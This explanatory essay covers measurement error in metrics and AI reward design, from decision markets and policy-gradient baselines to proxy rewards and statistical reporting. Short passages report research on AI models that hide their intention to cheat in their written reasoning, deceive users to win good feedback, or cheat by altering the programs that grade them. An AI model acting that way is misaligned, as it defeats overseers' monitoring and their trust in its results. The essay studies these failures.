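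Hanson argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the bias would rarely change which option looks best. His evidence is a set of hypothetical cases in which he varied how a company's value with its current chief executive relates to its value with a new one. These cases show that the bias need not change which option looks best, but they don't show how often it would do so in real governments. Hanson hopes to test possible remedies in laboratory experiments.

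He also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the proposals that a decision market would otherwise accept. In the town, this would barely change the prices if the market mixed random rejections with ordinary ones. The forecast without expansion would fall only from 88% to 87.7%, still well above the 84% with expansion. A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to treat random rejections separately, and in this example it would. When the council wants to expand, a cut is coming 80% of the time, so a separate market for random rejections would forecast

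0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82%

Comparing this with 84% gives the correct effect of two percentage points. The method is the same as drawing lots for places on the course, and it has a similar drawback, since the council must sometimes turn down a policy it believes in. The separate market would also settle only 2.5% of the time, so traders would tie up money in bets that the council would nearly always refund.

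In January 2026, Hanson added a note that the blogger Scott Alexander thought he had found a solution. Even a market free of selection bias would need protection from people who want a particular decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone could push up the price of their own proposal in markets that govern digital tokens, without adding matching value for the tokens' holders. It concludes that such markets cannot yet run safely without human reviewers.

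### Grading an AI model's steps or its answers

Researchers who train AI models to solve maths problems also have to choose whether to check each step of a model's reasoning or only its final answer. Checking only the final answer takes less work, but two mistakes can cancel each other out and give a correct answer, and the training will then reward both mistakes.

Early studies found advantages in grading a model's reasoning steps instead of only its final answers. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues found that both methods led to similar rates of wrong answers on school-level problems, but that models needed feedback on their steps, or a learned imitation of it, to reason correctly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues trained graders to pick the best of many attempted solutions to harder problems.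 The grader trained on individual steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

Some later developers got better results by rewarding final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 model R1 largely by rewarding correct answers to maths problems and code that passed tests. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* lists step-by-step grading among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The researchers found it hard to define a step or to judge reliably whether one was correct, and warned that a model in training would learn to exploit the grader.

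Grading the reasoning can also make it less honest. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to avoid the penalty by hiding the intention while continuing to cheat.

Checking the final answer is little help when the task is to prove a theorem, because the conclusion is known from the start. DeepSeek's researchers therefore returned to grading the reasoning in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). They trained one model to check proofs and used its verdicts to train another to write them. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a proof whose steps are all valid must have a true conclusion, whereas a patient can die even if the doctor follows every recommended step.

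## Measurement error in the rewards and scores of AI systems

Whether developers grade an AI model's steps or its final answers, training uses the grades as numbers called rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, then repeats this in the new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less.

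External factors affect rewards much as they affect a placement rate. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network and loses reward when users have slow connections. The number of users with slow connections also depends on how many customers are online, where they are, the weather, and whether a traffic accident or a big news story has increased demand.

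Unlike most town councils, an agent in training can randomize its choices thousands of times. Its policy picks actions at random with known probabilities, so in any given state, good luck is equally likely whichever action it picks. External factors that the agent cannot influence therefore add noise to its rewards but not bias. The noise slows learning but does not, on average, push it in the wrong direction.

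### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose the council uses a program to decide each week whether to give trainees interview practice or send them straight to employers. The warehouse is hiring in half the weeks, and the program can't tell in advance which ones. With practice, 14 trainees find work in a hiring week and 6 in a quiet week. Without practice, the numbers are 13 and 5. Practice therefore adds one job in either kind of week, which is much less than the eight added when the warehouse is hiring.

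The policy gradient, a common learning method, makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that this method credits an action with everything that happens afterwards. After a hiring week, the program becomes much more likely to repeat whatever it did.

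The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, so that only better-than-expected results make an action more likely. The table shows how far each kind of week pushes the program towards practice if it currently chooses each action half the time. A minus sign means a push towards sending trainees straight to employers.

| Week and action | Reward | Push with no baseline | Push with a baseline of 9.5 | Push with a baseline of 13.5 in hiring weeks and 5.5 in quiet ones |
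|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, practice | 14 | +14 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| Hiring, employers | 13 | −13 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Quiet, practice | 6 | +6 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Quiet, employers | 5 | −5 | +4.5 | +0.5 |
| Average | 9.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The average push is the same in all three cases, so the baselines introduce no bias. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action pushes one way as often as the other, so its effect cancels out. But the noise differs greatly. Reducing the standard error to half of the average push takes about 1,700 weeks with no baseline, 256 weeks with a baseline of 9.5, and one week with the last baseline.

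Simulating 1,700 weeks might take a few seconds, but in the town they would take 33 years, and the labour market would change in that time. The averages are just as unbiased outside a simulation, but the agent may never collect enough data to benefit from them.

The program also doesn't estimate how many trainees would have found work without the centre, and it doesn't need to, because it compares one action with another and whatever the two have in common cancels out. The average level of the external factors cancelled out of the manager's bonus formula for the same reason. An agent can therefore learn the best policy from a reward that doesn't measure the centre's total contribution.

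### Difference rewards

Other agents can also add noise to a reward. Suppose all 100 centres in the region use such programs, and each program's reward is the total number of people in work. Any one program's reward then depends mostly on the other 99. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes a simulation in which 168 agents each choose a night to visit a bar, and predicts that a reward based on the overall result will be hard for any single agent to learn from.

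Rewarding each program for its own trainees' jobs would reduce the noise, but it would also reward the program for taking jobs from other centres' trainees. A difference reward avoids both problems. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

where *G* is the result for the whole system, *z* is what all the agents do, and *z*₋ᵢ is the same without agent *i*. If a trainee takes a vacancy that someone from another centre would otherwise have filled, the region has as many people in work as it would have had without the program, so the difference reward is zero. Nothing the agent does can change how the system would have fared without it. An action that raises its difference reward by one job therefore raises the regional total by one job as well.

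In a simulation, designers can measure an agent's effect exactly by removing it and rerunning the system with the same random draws. Some early work instead used a shortcut called the "wonderful life" utility, described in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. This method replaces the agent's part in the record with a fixed value and recalculates the total, without working out what the other agents would have done.

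The shortcut saves designers from having to predict a world without the agent, but it can give the wrong reward when other people would respond to the agent's absence. Suppose two vacancies are open, and a jobseeker from another centre can fill only the first. If the program's trainee takes the first, one person finds work, and if he takes the second, two do. Removing the trainee from the record lowers the total by one in either case, so the shortcut gives both actions the same reward. A full rerun without the trainee gives zero for the first action and one for the second, because the other jobseeker then takes the first vacancy.

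Nobody can rerun events in the region outside a simulation, so the government would have to estimate how many of the vacancies other people would have filled. This displacement problem also affects randomised trials.

Even in a simulation, agents' exact contributions may not add up to what they achieved together. Suppose a trainer and a job coach together place 30 people in jobs, but either alone would place only 10. Removing either one would reduce placements by 20, so their difference rewards add up to 40. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example with three agents whose difference rewards add up to 15, one more than their joint result.

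The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. Whoever joins first adds 10 jobs and whoever joins second adds 20, so each gets credit for 15. With many agents, there are too many orders to calculate, so researchers usually sample some of them.

The coach's contribution is exactly 20 jobs or exactly 15, depending on the question. A council thinking of dismissing the coach needs the first figure. The second is more useful for dividing a shared bonus.

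### Removing reward that no action affects

Dietterich and colleagues split the state into external variables *x*, which no action can change, and all the rest, *e*. The next value of *x* must depend only on its current value, not on *e* or the action *a*. They then split the reward in the same way:

*r* = *r*ₑₓₒ(*x*) + *r*ₑₙ𝒹(*e*, *x*, *a*)

The expected return also splits into an external part, which no action can affect, and a remaining part. Any policy that is best for the remaining part is therefore best overall. If designers know the split, they can remove the external reward without changing which policies are best.

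The second part can still depend on external variables. If a forklift course leads to more jobs when the warehouse is hiring, those extra jobs remain in the reward because they depend on the agent's decision to offer the course. The reward excludes only the jobs that people would have found whatever the agent did.

Removing external reward usually speeds up learning, but not always. With *X* for the external part of the return and *N* for the rest, Dietterich and colleagues show that removal reduces the variance only if

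Var(*X*) > −2 Cov(*X*, *N*)

Suppose that in a good year 55% of trainees would find work without the course and the course adds 5 percentage points, while in a bad year 40% would and the course adds 20. The placement rate is 60% in both years, so a single year is enough to learn the policy's average result. If the reward subtracts the share who would have found work anyway, it is 5 in a good year and 20 in a bad one, and the agent needs more data to learn the average.

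The researchers built a task that breaks this condition. As they predicted, an agent that used the true split learned more slowly than one that used the full reward. To their surprise, agents that estimated the split from data learned about as fast as the full-reward agent, because the algorithms had found further external variation that the researchers had not noticed.

They also tested the method on the mobile network problem, using a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells. Agents trained without the estimated external reward finished learning after 165 steps. The ordinary agent had made only 73% of the improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

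To estimate the split, the algorithms find variables that the agent's actions don't help to predict, use regression to predict the reward from those variables, and train the agent on the remainder. This is the same calculation as adjusting a hospital's death rate for its patients' risks, but errors in it matter less here. The agent compares actions in the same state, so a poor prediction based only on external variables subtracts the same amount from each action's reward and doesn't change which action looks best. Hospitals treat different patients, so a poor prediction can favour one hospital over another.

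A mistake about which variables are external is more serious. If the algorithm treats forklift licences as external when they depend on which course the agent chooses, it removes part of the reward the agent earned.

Designers can sometimes use a system's structure to rule out an agent's influence on a result. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks in which an agent's influence spreads by at most one link per time step. Rewards that this influence has not yet reached cannot depend on the agent's policy, so leaving them out doesn't change the average direction of learning.

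### Separating skill from luck

In an example from *Skill or Luck?* (2024), two people buy lottery tickets with their favourite numbers and only one wins. The winner was clearly lucky, but separating skill from luck is much harder when someone takes many actions and the rewards come later.

Mesnard and colleagues imagine Alice, who is learning football and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. An ordinary baseline is calculated as if Megan were average, which gives the team a 50% chance of winning. The win is therefore better than expected, and the algorithm reinforces Alice's mistakes. A baseline that included Megan's skill would have predicted the win, and Alice would have received almost no credit.

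Nobody knew how good Megan was when the game began, but using that information afterwards is legitimate because Alice's play did not cause it. In general, the algorithm can compute its baseline from any summary of later events that is statistically independent of the action, given the state. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the learning signal then remains unbiased, and that the gap between the return and the baseline varies no more than it would with an ordinary baseline. The last column of the table for the council's program, which shows whether the warehouse was hiring, is an example because the program receives that information only after the week has ended.

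The method fails if the summary contains information about the action. For example, if the summary includes the number of trainees who found work, the baseline can predict the reward perfectly, so every action appears to make no difference and the program learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this result to learned helplessness.

To prevent this, they train one neural network to summarise later events and another to guess the action from the summary. Training penalises the first network whenever its summary helps the second network guess the action.

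One test of the new method used a simulated world of three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third if it has the key. Opening the door earns a reward of 1. In the noisy version, all the apples in a run are worth either 1 or 10 each, so an agent that collects them all gets 10 or 100 depending on luck. A standard method needed about three billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. The new method learned to do so quickly and consistently.

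In a simpler test, however, the new method did worse when rewards contained very little noise. The summaries still contained some information about the action, so the algorithm counted part of the agent's own success as luck. When there is little luck to remove, this error can do more harm than leaving the luck in.

With a simulator, designers can also replay a particular run. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace some of the agent's actions, keep the original random events while the replay matches the original run, and draw new ones where the two differ. They then use Shapley values to divide the change in the return among the actions. In one test, the agent's first choice led either to a task that rewarded skill or to a coin toss. Several older methods did at least as well as theirs when no noise was added to the rewards, but theirs beat them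 all when the noise was large.

The credit also depends on the replacement actions. Li and colleagues used a task where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They first compared the agent with one that moved at random, and nearly every step earned similar credit. When they compared it with one that could already find its way but ignored walls, the steps after the door earned almost none. Holland's point that an effect is always relative to an alternative therefore applies even when researchers control the whole environment.

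To replay a run exactly, researchers need the random draws behind it as well as a simulator that produces results, because different causal models can generate the same data, as Mesnard and colleagues note. Without those draws, researchers can't tell from the records what would have happened in a particular run had the system acted differently, just as they couldn't tell from a perfect trial of a training course which trainees it had helped. Li and colleagues work around this problem by assuming that chance events in different states are independent. This assumption doesn't change which policy is best, but it can affect the credit for a single run.

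### When the agent can influence the error

All of these methods deal with errors that the agent can't influence. If its actions can increase the error, the agent will learn to do so during training. The council's program could raise its reward by sending trainees to one-week jobs. No baseline would discourage this, because these jobs do raise the reward, and more training would make the problem worse.

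*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this with an agent whose reward counts only some of the things people value. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the sum of the squares of the four quantities is capped at 100.

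The best possible site has 5 each of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18, and the reward counts only revenue and engagement. If no quantity can fall below zero, the agent ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. The reward has risen from 6 to 14.1, while the true value has fallen from 18 to 14.1. The true value may have risen as high as 20 along the way, so someone who checked early could have concluded that the reward was working.

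The general result has a simple proof. If an uncounted quantity is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted one. A state that maximises the reward must therefore have every uncounted quantity at its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an uncounted quantity can fall far enough. This holds when, for any level of true value, the states that reach that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in one quantity cannot keep making up for ever larger losses in another.

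The reward in this model is an exact function of the state, and external factors play no part. The agent does harm because the function leaves things out.

### Neth's conditions for failure

Neth argues that this condition doesn't show when maximising a proxy is harmful. In his example, the true value is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them so that

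2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

In the best achievable state, *x* and *y* are each about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises only *x* will reduce *y* to zero, so 2ˣ can rise to 19 and *x* to about 4.25. The true value is then also about 4.25.

The world's true value is now 4.25, which is down from 6 if it started at (3, 3) but up from 4 if it started at (2, 2). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in both cases, so it can't be used to tell harm from improvement. When the world starts at (2, 2), the agent does no net harm because beauty can't fall below zero.

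Neth also objects that the condition excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. If he converts *x* + *y* to a scale from 0 to 1 while keeping every state in the same order, the condition no longer holds, even though the agent does exactly what it did before and someone who started at (3, 3) is still worse off.

He proposes two conditions of his own.

- **Minimal Balance:** in every achievable state with the highest true value, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum.
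- **Actual Balance:** at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy will miss the best achievable state, and if Actual Balance holds, it will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a value above 4.25.

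A narrow target can therefore do more harm in a town with a good training centre than in a town with a bad one. If the centre already combines placements with mentoring, losing the mentoring may do more harm than the extra placements do good. Even a crude target may improve a centre that does neither well.

Neth's conditions don't show how soon the harm begins, because the proofs concern only where the process ends. Checking Actual Balance also requires some idea of how much the uncounted features matter. A council may have a reasonable idea of this even if it can't measure those features.

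Stopping the agent once things get worse is harder when outside factors also affect the result. Neth's model assumes that the agent causes every change, but in a real town, true value could fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's hostile actions while the agent was doing good. If life in the town gets worse in the year the large employer cuts a shift, the council still has to work out whether its program contributed. Neth leaves this problem of attribution open.

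### Rewards learned from human ratings

Many designers can't write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so they ask people to compare answers. They then train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and train the chatbot to get high scores from that model. The reward is therefore a statistical estimate, and it can measure things that tend to accompany quality instead of quality itself.

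Answer length is a simple example. Suppose people have rated 100 answers from a careers chatbot and liked half of them. Of the 50 liked answers, 40 were long, compared with 10 of the 50 disliked ones. Given one liked and one disliked answer, a reward model that scored answers only by length, with ties broken at random, would pick the liked one 80% of the time, which its designers might consider a good result.

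When the chatbot trains against this reward model, it learns to exploit length, a confounder in the ratings, by making every answer long. Its score rises to the maximum, but if it has only added padding, people may not like any more of its answers than before.

Designers could detect the problem by comparing only liked and disliked answers of the same length. On those pairs, this reward model would be right half of the time, no better than chance. Designers could then subtract the effect of length from the reward, but a complete answer sometimes needs more words than an incomplete one, so removing everything associated with length would penalise the chatbot for being thorough.

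Neth cites a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in a more realistic setting. As they trained language models against a reward model, the true score first improved and then declined. They could measure the true score only because they used a second, larger reward model in place of human judges. The experiment is three years old, so its curves are better evidence that over-optimisation happens than of when it would begin in a current system. Heavy-tailed errors, as described in the theorems, could explain such declines, and so could omitted features.

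Over-optimisation can also happen when the ratings accurately record what users like. Neth cites research by Williams and colleagues (2025) on language models that learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Predicting the feedback better would not solve that problem, because people can like an answer that misleads them.

### One AI model with very different scores

Measurement problems remain after training, when evaluators test what a model can do. Suppose a model solves 60% of the puzzles in a benchmark with one test harness and 95% with another. A harness is the software that passes the puzzles to the model, tracks earlier moves and carries out the model's actions. The second harness might keep a better record of what the model has already tried.

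As with the temperature of the steel rod, whether the harness is a source of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A customer who will use the model with the second harness may care more about the higher score. Someone comparing models from different companies needs to hold the harness constant. But even a shared harness may suit some models better than others, so the scores may not measure ability alone.

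A score can also depend on how evaluators count runs in which the model cheats, for instance by altering the program that checks its work. Suppose a model succeeds without cheating in 40 of 100 runs, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 70% if evaluators count the cheated runs as successes and 40% if they count them as failures.

Testing the model on more tasks of the same kind would not close this gap, because the two figures are based on different definitions of success. Cheated runs arguably count as successes if the aim is to measure how often the model produces an accepted result. If the aim is to measure how well it can do the work honestly, counting them as successes overstates its ability, and counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating.

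As with the training centre, we can only give bounds. If the model had never cheated, its success rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 70%, because nobody saw whether it would have succeeded in the 30 runs where it cheated.

Unlike the council, evaluators can close the loophole, reset the task and run the same model again. The new runs will estimate how often the model succeeds without exploiting a loophole, provided it doesn't then turn to another one that the evaluators have missed.

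## Choosing a metric when some error will remain

The council cannot repeat the year from the same starting point, so any metric it chooses will have some error. How much error the council can accept depends on what it wants to decide.

### How much precision a decision needs

Suppose the town has a second, cheaper centre that also trains 200 people and costs 120,000 a year. If each additional job is worth 20,000, this centre is worth funding if it adds more than six jobs, or 3 percentage points. A study puts its contribution at 10 points, with a standard error of 4. If the council knows nothing else about the centre, it can treat this result as a belief in the shape of a normal curve, centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 4. (If it has records of similar centres, it should first shrink the estimate towards their average.)

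The council will fund the centre, which is a mistake only if the true contribution is below 3 points. The chance of that is 4%, and the average shortfall in those cases is about 1.6 points. Knowing the exact contribution would improve the council's result by 0.04 × 1.6, or about 0.06 points, on average. Decision analysts call this the expected value of perfect information.

The general formula comes from averaging over all possible mistakes. Let *m* be the estimate, *s* its standard error, *t* the threshold and *z* = |*m* − *t*|/*s* the distance between estimate and threshold in standard errors. If the truth lies *u* standard errors from the estimate, in the direction of the threshold, the council loses *s*(*u* − *z*) when *u* is greater than *z* and nothing otherwise. The average of this loss over the normal curve is

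expected gain = *s* × [φ(*z*) − *z* × (1 − Φ(*z*))]

where φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below *z*. The table compares the centre with another whose estimate is 4 points, with the same standard error.

| | Estimate of 10 points | Estimate of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold (*z*) | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance that funding is a mistake | 4% | 40% |
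| Average shortfall if it is | 1.6 points | 2.9 points |
| Expected gain from perfect information | 0.06 points | 1.15 points |
| Value of that gain, at 40,000 a point | 2,600 a year | 46,000 a year |

Both estimates are equally precise, but better information is worth almost 18 times as much for the second.

No study provides perfect information, so these figures are upper limits. Suppose a lottery with about 300 people in each group would give a second, independent estimate with the same standard error of 4. Combining the two estimates would typically move the council's belief by 4²/√(4² + 4²), or 2.8 points. With 2.8 in place of *s*, the formula gives an expected gain of 0.70 points for the centre whose estimate is 4, and 0.006 for the other. If the council keeps its decision for five years, the study is worth up to 140,000 for the first centre and about 1,200 for the second.

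A standard error usually measures only noise. If the council suspects that the study's comparison group was biased by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 3 points, its uncertainty rises from 4 points to 5. The value of perfect information about the centre with the estimate of 10 then nearly triples, to 0.18 points. But more data of the same kind would capture only part of that value, because the bias would remain.

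### Four ways a metric goes wrong

These calculations assume that the council's measurement doesn't change anyone's behavior. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) considers what happens when it does and traces the failures of metrics to four sources.

The first is unsuitable data. People tend to measure what is easy. For example, nutrition researchers rely on what people say they eat. The h-index, which rates scientists by how often others cite their papers, owed much of its appeal to a database that made it easy to look up. Telephoning each trainee after six months is appealing for the same reason.

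The second is imperfect correlation between the metric and the goal, the problem that made the top-ranked centres look better than they were.

The third is rewarding something that accompanies success without causing it. In one of Manheim's examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she gives marks for asking questions. Students then ask pointless questions, and everyone can end up learning less.

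The last is a goal that is unclear or contradictory. Suppose half of the councillors want the centre to fill vacancies quickly and the other half want it to start careers. A short forklift course gets 70% of its trainees into work at once, but only 30% are still working two years later. For a longer electrical course, the figures are 45% and 60%. If the two goals count equally, the electrical course scores higher, by 52.5 to 50. If quick placement counts for 60% of the score, the forklift course scores higher, by 54 to 51. The council cannot determine which weights to use by collecting more data on the trainees.

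Manheim recommends structured discussion in such cases, followed by a compromise that everyone can accept even if nobody thinks it ideal. He argues that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing. That seems right when a lot of money depends on the score, because staff will work hard towards a combination that no councillor wants. If the council only publishes the two figures side by side, the disagreement does much less damage.

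### What the remedies cost

Manheim describes several ways to make a metric harder to game. They have different effects on noise and bias, and each has a price.

| Remedy | Noise | Bias | Gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use several measures | Less, if their errors are unrelated | Less, if they cover what the first measure left out | Less, unless one trick raises them all | Clarity |
| Keep the metric secret | No change | No change | Less, until people work it out | Trust and useful feedback |
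| Choose measures or weights at random | More | No change | Less | Fairness |
| Choose the metric afterwards | No change | Possibly more | Less | Fairness and trust |

Using several measures, which Manheim calls diversification, helps most when the measures fail for different reasons. Suppose two measures of the centre's contribution each have an error of 10 points. Averaging them reduces the error to 7.1 points if the two errors are unrelated. If both measures depend on the local economy and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of 9.5 points. Placements and graduates' earnings in the same town are probably closer to the second case.

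Additional measures can also protect work that a narrow metric would crowd out. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art does not count towards it. Adding even a crude measure of time spent on art reduces the pressure to cut art lessons. But testing more subjects does not prevent cheating, and it takes up more lesson time.

Combining several measures into one number can hide what they show separately. Suppose centre A finds jobs for 65% of its 160 short-term unemployed trainees and 30% of its 40 long-term unemployed trainees. Centre B finds jobs for 70% of its 60 short-term and 35% of its 140 long-term unemployed trainees. B does better with both groups, but its overall rate is 45.5% compared with A's 58%, because most of its trainees are long-term unemployed and harder to place. Publishing a separate rate for each group would show that B does better with both.

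Secrecy works for exams because students know the subject without knowing the questions. The council could likewise tell its managers that it wants lasting jobs without saying which records it will check. Managers will eventually infer the metric from their bonuses, and officials who are judged on the results have a reason to leak it. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best when an organisation uses them once and then changes them. A manager who doesn't know what the council is measuring also learns little from a low score.

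Randomising checks can be much fairer than randomising rewards. If the council surveys trainees on a date known in advance, a one-week job timed for that date counts as much as a permanent one. If it waits 26 weeks and then picks one of those weeks at random, the one-week job has a 1 in 26 chance of counting, while a job that lasted throughout is certain to count. Random audits have a similar effect. If a manager invents 10 of her 120 placements and the council checks 20 at random, it has an 85% chance of finding at least one fake. Randomising the weights in her bonus formula would also discourage gaming, but it would increase her risk and could reward two equally good managers differently.

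Choosing the metric afterwards lets the council ignore a measure that staff have manipulated, but it also lets officials favour their friends or justify a decision they have already made. Even honest officials can introduce bias this way. If three measures are equally good and have independent errors, picking the most flattering one overstates the result by 0.85 standard errors on average. Manheim suggests fixing the list of measures in advance, allowing changes only to their weights or to which ones are used, and letting an uninvolved third party decide.

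Secrecy, randomisation and late choice do not correct for the warehouse's effect. If the main problem with the placement rate is luck, these remedies would reduce trust and fairness, and the council would still have a misleading score.

Another option is to set a fixed standard instead of rewarding the highest possible score. Manheim argues that salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a fixed target are less likely to alienate customers than those who gain from every extra sale. Holmström's salesperson, however, pushed sales into the next month once she had reached her target. A limit can also become a target. After regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible. A fixed standard makes sense where results beyond it are mostly luck or manipulation, but a constant reward per result is better where each additional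 result is worth the same and hard to fake.

These choices are easier if the council looks for loopholes before it launches the metric. Manheim recommends asking people to imagine how they would cheat, then changing the metric or the conditions for the reward. He also warns against closing every loophole with another rule. If a school pays teachers for hours in the classroom and then adds required hours for planning and meeting colleagues, teachers lose the freedom to decide which of these helps their pupils most.

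### Reporting the error that remains

Suppose two centres have estimated contributions of 10 and 7 points, each with a standard error of 4. A league table would rank the first centre higher, but the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 5.7, so if nothing else is known about the centres, there is a 30% chance that the second is better. Printing intervals of about 2 to 18 and −1 to 15 shows this uncertainty much more clearly than ranks do.

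Readers can misuse intervals as well. Two centres with estimates of 10 and 22 would have intervals of 2 to 18 and 14 to 30. Because these overlap, many people would conclude that the centres might be equally good. But the difference between the estimates is 12 points, which is larger than the 11-point margin of error on that difference. When the council compares two centres, it should publish the interval for the difference between them.

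A minimum sample size keeps the noisiest figures out of a table. For a placement rate near 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 25 trainees, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400, so the right minimum depends on how large a difference matters. Britain's Office for National Statistics reports that even though its survey has grown, its redundancy estimates still change a lot from quarter to quarter because they concern a small group.

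Minimum group sizes also have drawbacks. A rule requiring at least 25 patients removed about a third of American hospitals from one comparison of heart-attack care. And if a centre's results for long-term unemployed people count only when it trains at least 25 of them, a manager who expects poor results has a reason to stop at 24. Pooling several years of data keeps small groups in the comparison but makes the figures less current.

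A large sample can also give false reassurance. Manski uses "incredible certitude" for claims that are more certain than the evidence justifies. According to the US National Academies, one of his examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts the effects of new laws ten years ahead without giving a range. *Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty* (2022), which builds on his work, notes that the Census Bureau reports the country's population to the last person. It adds that agencies often acknowledge only sampling error, and report even that well away from the headline.

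Manski (2014), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, separates three kinds of uncertainty. Transitory uncertainty shrinks as more data arrive, as when an agency revises its first estimate of national income. Permanent uncertainty comes from data that never arrive, such as the answers of people who refuse to take part in a survey. Conceptual uncertainty is about what a figure means, such as a seasonally adjusted one. Agencies can calculate sampling error by established methods but have no equally settled way to measure these other errors.

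British employment figures show how much error a published margin can leave out. For December 2023 to February 2024, the ONS put the UK employment rate at 74.5%, with a margin of 0.6 points either way. The bulletin warned about problems with survey responses, but the margin covered only sampling error. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes how ONS researchers later linked the survey to tax records and reweighted it to correct for missing employees. This raised the estimated employment rate for Great Britain at the start of 2024 by 0.8 points, more than the published UK margin.

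The new figure is not definitive either. The ONS describes the research as a proof of concept and has not revised its official statistics. A fixed correction would not have worked, because the bias changed direction. According to the ONS, the survey seems to have included too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and too few again after that.

A changing bias also distorts trends. In November 2026 the ONS announced that unemployment had fallen by 0.3 percentage points to 4.6%. News Anyway's *UK unemployment rate falls to 4.6% as vacancies drop 22,000 to 690,000* (2026) reports the agency's explanation that the fall partly reflected a change in the households it interviewed. The group leaving the survey had higher unemployment than the group replacing it. Over the same three months, payroll records showed 32,000 fewer employees. Curtis (2026), in *We don’t know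 how many people are unemployed*, complains that ministers get blamed or credited for rises and falls that may not have happened.

When some people don't respond to a survey, it is more useful for a statistical office to give the sampling margin and show how far the estimate moves under a few plausible assumptions about them than to publish the widest possible range. That range can be too wide to help. The Economics Observatory reports that the response rate for the main American labour-market survey has fallen from over 90% in 2010 to below 70%. Without any assumption about the missing people, Manski's bounds on the employment rate would be more than 30 points wide.

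Some officials worry that admitting uncertainty will cost them the public's trust. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which explains the European Food Safety Authority's approach, finds some evidence for this and some for the opposite. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, an online randomised trial about COVID-19 vaccines, concludes that speaking with unwarranted certainty can help at first but do damage later. It also cites earlier research in which ranges increased worry and reduced understanding. The council should therefore explain in a sentence or two why its range is wide.

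### Human judgement and delegation

The council could also rely less on scores. An experienced inspector might notice that a centre's trainees are learning little, or that its manager has found employers nobody else knew about. Manheim suggests combining such judgements with numbers. He gives the example of programmers, who can see when a colleague is writing code quickly but carelessly. People can game this kind of rating too, by flattering their colleagues or trying to look busy, and rating each other takes time away from their work.

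Judgement is also noisy. Trained reviewers can disagree about whether a hospital death was avoidable, and the students in Baron and Hershey's experiment rated the same medical decision higher when the patient survived. Suppose centres' contributions have a standard deviation of 5 points and the errors in an inspector's estimates have a standard deviation of 8. The reliability of one inspector's rating is then 25/(25 + 64), or 0.28, slightly better than the 0.2 of a single year's placement rate. The average of three independent inspectors' ratings would have a reliability of 0.54, but averaging would not remove a bias that all three share, such as being impressed by smart classrooms.

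Combining one inspector's rating with the placement rate, each weighted by its precision, would give a reliability of 0.39. This gain depends on their errors being unrelated, so the inspector should write down a rating before seeing the placement rate. Otherwise a good year for the town will count twice, by raising both the placement rate and the inspector's opinion of the manager.

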